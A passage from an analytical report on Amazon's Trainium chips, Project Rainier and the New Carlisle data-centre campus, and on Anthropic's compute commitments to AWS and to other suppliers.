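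How much this helps depends on the model. Patel and colleagues see little benefit in paying for switches for dense models, which rarely need all-to-all exchanges. For generating text with mixture-of-experts models, they consider 64 chips enough up to 2–3 trillion parameters and see a clear benefit from 144 only above 4 trillion. They also expected most Trainium3 chips made for 2026 to go into the smaller system, because it is air-cooled and fits into existing buildings.

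Amazon advertises that the 144-chip Trainium3 UltraServer has 4.4 times the compute of a Trn2 UltraServer. More than half of that increase comes from having 2.25 times as many chips, since each chip is about 1.9 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, which most people outside the leading laboratories still use for training, a Trainium3 chip is no faster than a Trainium2, though its memory and links are faster.

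### Plans for Trainium4

AWS plans to release Trainium4 in the second half of 2027. According to 智东西, AWS said at its December 2026 conference that up to 1,152 chips would share one scale-up network. Each chip would have ten times Trainium3's compute, five times its memory bandwidth, and twice its memory capacity and NeuronLink bandwidth. A year earlier, AWS had targeted six times the compute and four times the memory bandwidth. AWS attributes part of the increase to AI agents, which ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's circuits and made one important circuit 30% more energy-efficient.

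AWS has not released Trainium4, and EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) treats its performance figures as projections. That is more careful than Dotson (2026), who writes in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* that the chip has already exceeded its goals. The tenfold figure may also apply only to 4-bit arithmetic, as the original sixfold target did. In 2025 Amazon promised half as large a gain in 8-bit arithmetic, which is more common in training. If that ratio still holds, 8-bit compute would rise about fivefold while each chip's NeuronLink bandwidth doubles. Communication would then be a tighter constraint than on Trainium3, although the larger group of chips would keep more of it off EFA.

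### Evidence of performance

Trainium has trained complete language models, but the runs that AWS's customers describe on the Trn1 page are small. The Japanese company Stockmark trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 220 billion tokens, using 16 Trn1 instances, or 256 chips. It said this cost 20% less than using equivalent GPU instances. The office-equipment company Ricoh trained a model of the same size in eight days. Stockmark's run used less than 1% of the advertised 30,000 chips and needed about 1/280 of the arithmetic of the 13,760-GPU run. It is decent evidence that the chips and software could train a model from start to finish, but almost no evidence of how the network performs at UltraCluster scale.

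AWS's claims about price are also hard to interpret. It advertised savings of up to 50% for Trn1 and claimed that Trn2 had 30–40% better price-performance than its H200 GPU instances. AWS sets both prices in these comparisons, so the advantage reflects its pricing as well as its engineering.

AWS told Patel and colleagues in 2025 that standard PyTorch code on Trainium3 reached 43% of the chip's 16-bit peak when training dense models and 20–30% when training mixtures of experts. Code hand-written for the chip reached about 60% and more than 40%, respectively. The 43% is well above the 27% of the large A100 run, but the 27% includes time lost to faults on a very large cluster, and a short test on a few machines would normally do better.

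SemiAnalysis tested Trainium3 in late 2026, but the detailed results concern inference, meaning the use of a finished model. For *AWS Challenger* (2026), Chen, Shan and Gao replayed real sessions of coding agents on a 64-chip system and compared its output per dollar with that of other accelerators. Trainium3 produced more per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 at every response speed they tested, and only Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin did better. Trainium3's main weakness was the wait for the first token. The test is more informative than AWS's advertising because the benchmark is open source and the workload realistic, though AWS engineers helped to validate some of the experiments. The comparison uses the cost of owning and running the machines, not what a customer pays AWS. Serving a model on one system also does not show how thousands of such systems would perform in a single training job.

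### The software

Software has long been the main objection to Trainium. When AWS released Trn1, it told customers they would need to change only a few lines of their code in PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building AI models. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn1 Instances for High-Performance Model Training are Now Available* shows one of those lines, a marker at the end of each training step. PyTorch normally runs each operation immediately, but on Trainium a compiler called XLA collected the operations until it reached the marker, then compiled and ran them together.

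This worked for simple models, but Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that it caused many bugs in complicated ones, especially where the next operation depended on the data. They also criticised Amazon's communication library for lacking the all-to-all operation that mixture-of-experts models need. AWS replied that the library had supported it for a year and that nobody had updated the public record of the problem. Expert programmers could avoid the compiler by writing code directly for the chip, as Anthropic's engineers did, but few customers had programmers who could do this.

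Amazon responded by rebuilding the PyTorch support. In December 2025 it announced a version that runs operations immediately and accepts PyTorch's own tools for splitting a model across chips, and it promised to make most of the software open source. In principle, most code now needs only the word "cuda" replaced by "neuron". For *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) tried the new software for a couple of weeks. They liked it and preferred Amazon's performance-analysis tool to Nvidia's, but they ran into several bugs and judged the software "nowhere close" to the maturity of CUDA, Nvidia's equivalent.

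The remaining gaps affect research more than inference. A company serving a finished model can tune its code once and use it for months, but researchers keep changing their model designs and need a much wider range of operations to work without special effort.

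## Project Rainier and Anthropic's use of it

In December 2024 AWS announced Project Rainier, its Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Amazon declared the cluster fully operational in October 2025, with nearly 500,000 chips already running Anthropic's work. By April 2026 Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude".

It is unclear when Anthropic reached a million Trainium2 chips. *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Claude was already running on that many in October 2025. Amazon's announcement now contains both that claim and a forecast of a million by the end of the year, so Amazon seems to have updated only part of the page. In December, Garman still gave the number as "over 500,000" in CRN's *AWS Trainium3 AI Is 'The Best Inference Platform In The World'*.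 The million reported in October was therefore probably a forecast. It may also include chips outside Rainier, since Anthropic's figure covers all the Trainium2 chips it uses.

Amazon also says that Rainier has more than five times the compute Anthropic used to train its previous models. Gadi Hutt of Annapurna Labs had earlier compared Rainier with "Anthropic's current largest training cluster", as quoted in Data Center Frontier's *Amazon's Project Rainier Sets New Standard for AI Supercomputing at Scale* (2025). If Amazon means the same cluster, it had the power of about 100,000 Trainium2 chips. Hutt didn't identify the cluster, so outsiders can't check the ratio. The ratio compares the capacity of two clusters, so a model trained on Rainier need not have used five times as much computation as its predecessor.

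### New Carlisle and the other sites

The main site is a 1,200-acre campus near New Carlisle, Indiana. According to DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025), construction began in September 2024 and seven of 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. The best independent record is *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, permits and press reports. It puts the first seven buildings in operation by June 2025 and 18 by October 2026.

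| Date | Buildings operating | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 | 686,000 |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,925 | 1,746,000 |

IT power is the power capacity available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. The last column gives compute as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

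The step past 1,000 megawatts is an estimate. Epoch AI's latest satellite image, from June 2026, shows roofs on buildings 17 and 18, but their generators and cooling were still under construction. The group assumes that both buildings were running by October because earlier ones took about that long. Its dates can be off by a couple of months. In November 2025, it expected the site to pass one gigawatt of total power, including cooling, in January 2026, but its later record implies March.

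Epoch AI now ranks New Carlisle as the largest known AI data centre by IT power. It is third by compute, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, because Trainium2 does less arithmetic per watt than newer chips. New Carlisle would draw 620 to 830 megawatts on average if it used 60–80% of its capacity, the range Epoch AI considers typical.

Accounts of the long-term plans roughly agree. SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025) reports 30 buildings and more than 2.2 gigawatts. Epoch AI expects 32 buildings and 2.3 gigawatts of total power, basing the power figure on an air-quality permit that Amazon's project needed in 2026. The cost figures differ much more. Press reports give $11 billion, while Epoch AI estimates $39.3 billion for the buildings now running, most likely because the lower figure excludes the chips.

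The first half-million chips were very probably all at New Carlisle, Indiana, although reports disagree. Garman told the business channel CNBC that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS: How 500,000 Trainium2 Chips Power Project Rainier*, and SiliconANGLE places nearly that number in the campus's seven buildings. Epoch AI's power-based estimate of 300,000 H100-equivalents corresponds to roughly 460,000 Trainium2 chips, since a Trainium2 has about two-thirds the 8-bit speed of an H100, but Epoch AI relied partly on Garman's statement to confirm that estimate. Amazon describes Rainier as spread over several US data centres and calls the Indiana county "one of the Project Rainier sites", though seven buildings can also fairly be called several data centres.

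It is unclear where the second half-million chips are. By the same conversion, the 16 buildings operating at New Carlisle in March 2026 had room for about 1.04 million Trainium2 chips, so that campus alone could account for Anthropic's figure the following month. Yet Albergotti's source placed Rainier in Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania. Amazon does have a site in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group found the company's buildings in Madison County by comparing satellite images with the Indiana campus. *Amazon's Constellation of Compute*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, lists Pennsylvania and North Carolina only as possibilities.

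### The April 2026 agreement and what AWS has delivered

In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years, in return for up to five gigawatts of capacity to train and run Claude. The agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3, Trainium4 and Amazon's Graviton processors, and includes an option on later chips. Nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity was to come online by the end of 2026. Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic at the same time, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and may invest up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets commercial milestones.

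Neither company appears to have published how much capacity AWS has delivered since, and the target is ambiguous. If it counts only capacity added after April, New Carlisle had contributed only about 127 megawatts by October, so most of the gigawatt would have to come from other sites or arrive in the last weeks of the year. If it counts capacity added since the start of 2026, New Carlisle had contributed about 411 megawatts. If "nearly 1GW total" includes chips already running before 2026, New Carlisle has probably met the target by itself. Anthropic called the capacity "new", which suggests one of the first two readings.

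AWS installs chips fast enough to make a new gigawatt possible. D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reports Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy as saying that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, AWS installs a million chips in 162 days, and they would draw about a gigawatt at roughly a kilowatt per chip, including each chip's share of the server. But Jassy's rate covers all customers and presumably all types of chip, so a new gigawatt for Anthropic between late April and December would take well over half of everything AWS installed. Other customers want the same supply, and Bishop (2026), in *Amazon earnings preview*, reports that AWS's capacity is booked for this year and most of next.

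The full five gigawatts would probably cost Anthropic much more than $100 billion. Epoch AI's estimates for New Carlisle work out to about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $190 billion for five. If the five gigawatts include cooling, the capital cost would still be around $160 billion at the same rate, and Amazon also has to pay for electricity and staff. Cheaper chips could narrow the gap, but the capacity is only described as "up to" five gigawatts, and the sum Anthropic has firmly committed would be unlikely to pay for all of it.

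### One training network or a fleet

Amazon calls Rainier an "EC2 UltraCluster of Trainium2 UltraServers". The machines are Trainium2 UltraServers, the 64-chip systems described earlier. But it is doubtful that the whole project is one UltraCluster, because AWS confines an UltraCluster to one Availability Zone and the Indiana and Mississippi sites are about 1,000 kilometres apart.

Amazon's page also loosely describes Rainier as "tens of thousands" of connected UltraServers, but 500,000 chips make only about 7,800 UltraServers, and a million make about 15,600.

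A single campus could be one UltraCluster. Amazon says EFA connects UltraServers "inside and across data centers", which is consistent with one cluster spanning neighbouring buildings in a zone. By the previous section's calculation, two trees of 128-port switches would also have room for 500,000 Trainium2 chips at full EFA speed. However, AWS's only stated maximum for a Trainium2 cluster was 100,000 chips. If AWS kept to that limit, the first seven buildings contain at least five separate networks. Epoch AI says of every site it covers that the buildings "may or may not be networked together".

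Separate networks would not necessarily prevent one large training run. Suppose Anthropic trained a dense model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per gradient, with a full copy of the training job in each of the seven buildings. Each building first sums its own gradients. The buildings then exchange the totals in a ring, and each sends 3.4 terabytes per step. With 100 terabits per second leaving each building, this takes 0.27 seconds. That connection would be less than 1% of the combined EFA bandwidth of the building's 70,000 or so chips. If a step uses 100 million tokens and the chips run at 40% of their peak, the arithmetic takes 4.5 seconds, so the exchange adds only 6% even without overlap. (The model size, batch size and connection speed are all assumptions.)

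The same scheme could work between states. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre, a short delay compared with a training step of several seconds. It would be harder to provide the tens of terabits per second of long-distance capacity required, and the one-zone rule means the traffic would have to use a conventional network path. Data Center Frontier describes Rainier's dispersed sites as "a unified training system", but gives no measurement or description of a run across them. The safest interpretation is that Rainier is a fleet of clusters, and that New Carlisle is the largest site where AWS may have built a single UltraCluster.

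Anthropic can run much of its work on separate groups of chips. Inference needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and learns from their scores, also spends much of its time generating text, which separate groups can do with little communication between them. SemiAnalysis argues that Trainium2 suits Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning because it offers a lot of memory bandwidth for its cost.

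### What half a million chips could compute

The peak speed in the earlier examples, 667 trillion operations per second per chip, is consistent with AWS's figures. AWS rates a 16-chip instance at 20.8 petaflops, or 1.3 petaflops per chip. That is evidently the speed for 8-bit arithmetic, and chips of this kind usually do 16-bit arithmetic at about half that speed. Albergotti quotes Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, on Rainier's potential speed of 1,300 exaflops, which is 1.3 petaflops multiplied by a million chips.

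At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 500,000 chips do 1.33 × 10^20 operations per second, or about 1.0 × 10^27 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds). That is enough to train a dense model with a trillion parameters on about 170 trillion tokens, and more than 200 times as many operations as the 13,760-GPU run described earlier.

No public evidence suggests that Anthropic did this. The calculation assumes that every chip works on one job, day and night, for three months. Albergotti reports that most of the chips do inference, and that Anthropic trains on some of them in the evening and pauses those runs during the day. The 40% is also a high estimate. Standard code for mixtures of experts fell well short of it in AWS's Trainium3 figures, and faults would reduce the average on a job of this size.

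With half the chips training for ten hours a day at 25% of their peak, the total falls to 1.4 × 10^26, less than a seventh of the first figure. These inputs are guesses too, but they are closer to the reported use. (A run with 8-bit arithmetic could in principle exceed the first figure, so it is a ceiling only for 16-bit training at 40%.)

### Which Claude models trained on Trainium

Anthropic uses Trainium for training. Its statement about one million chips covers training, and Garman told CNBC in October 2025 that Rainier "is running and training their models today", as TheFly reported. Amazon says Annapurna's engineers use feedback from Claude's training workloads to design later chips and talk with Anthropic's team almost daily. As supplier and customer, both companies have an interest in Trainium's reputation, but such joint engineering would make little sense if Anthropic used the chips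 only for inference.

The evidence doesn't show which particular models used the chips. In December 2025 Garman said only that Rainier was helping Anthropic to build the next generations of Claude. Smith's *AWS CEO: All Latest Anthropic Models Trained on Amazon Trainium* quotes him as saying that "all of Anthropic's latest models are trained on Trainium", but the page is labelled as AI-generated, so it is a poor basis for such a sweeping claim.

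Even if the quotation is accurate, it doesn't show how much of the training ran on Trainium. Developers first train a model on a large amount of text, which takes a large, tightly connected cluster, and then refine it with reinforcement learning and other methods. A model could still count as "trained on Trainium" if only the second stage ran there. The evening schedule suits work that can stop and restart, such as reinforcement learning or smaller experiments, though a large run can also resume from saved copies of the model. Crediting Rainier with a particular Claude model would require a system card or technical report that identifies the model and the chips used for each stage.

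### Does Anthropic depend on AWS?

Anthropic calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Anthropic also helped design Trainium2, and SemiAnalysis wrote that the chip was becoming close to a custom-silicon programme for Anthropic. Software tuned for Trainium doesn't run on other chips without further work. *Is Anthropic's $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* (Burke, 2026) argues that the April agreement ties Anthropic to one provider's chip plans.

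Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110.0 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, a newsletter article on the version of Anthropic's share prospectus filed on 2 November. If Anthropic uses less, it pays the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to remedy it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, so a fall in demand would reduce its margins.

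But the same prospectus is the best evidence that Anthropic has alternatives to Amazon. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, which is more than it owes Amazon and is due over a shorter period. It also owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes further deals worth up to $120.5 billion for Nvidia GPUs owned by SpaceX. Anthropic has also started to lease its own data centres, with $125.2 billion of rent over five years. Its software assigns work to Trainium, Google's TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, which the company says reduces its dependence on any one supplier.

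Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is between 12% and about 20% of its total commitments, depending on the estimate of the total. Sean gives $895.4 billion for all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure commitments, which puts Amazon's share at 12%. Forlini's total, from the first public version of the prospectus a week earlier, is $542–567 billion, which puts it at about 20%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arrives at roughly $800 billion from that same first version, so Forlini's total probably leaves out some of the deals.

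Anthropic therefore seems able to avoid long-term dependence on AWS, but it could not replace AWS quickly. It would need to find the equivalent of a million Trainium2 chips, and according to its prospectus, the other big suppliers also need compute for their own AI products. Moving inference would probably be easier than moving a large training run, because Anthropic could move it one copy of the model at a time.

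Amazon also depends on Anthropic. daily.dev's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, states that AWS had deployed 1.4 million Trainium chips across three generations and that Claude ran on more than a million of them, or over 70%. Amazon therefore needed Anthropic as a customer to justify the programme. OpenAI's agreement to take two gigawatts of Trainium capacity reduces that reliance, but it also gives Anthropic a large rival for the same chips.
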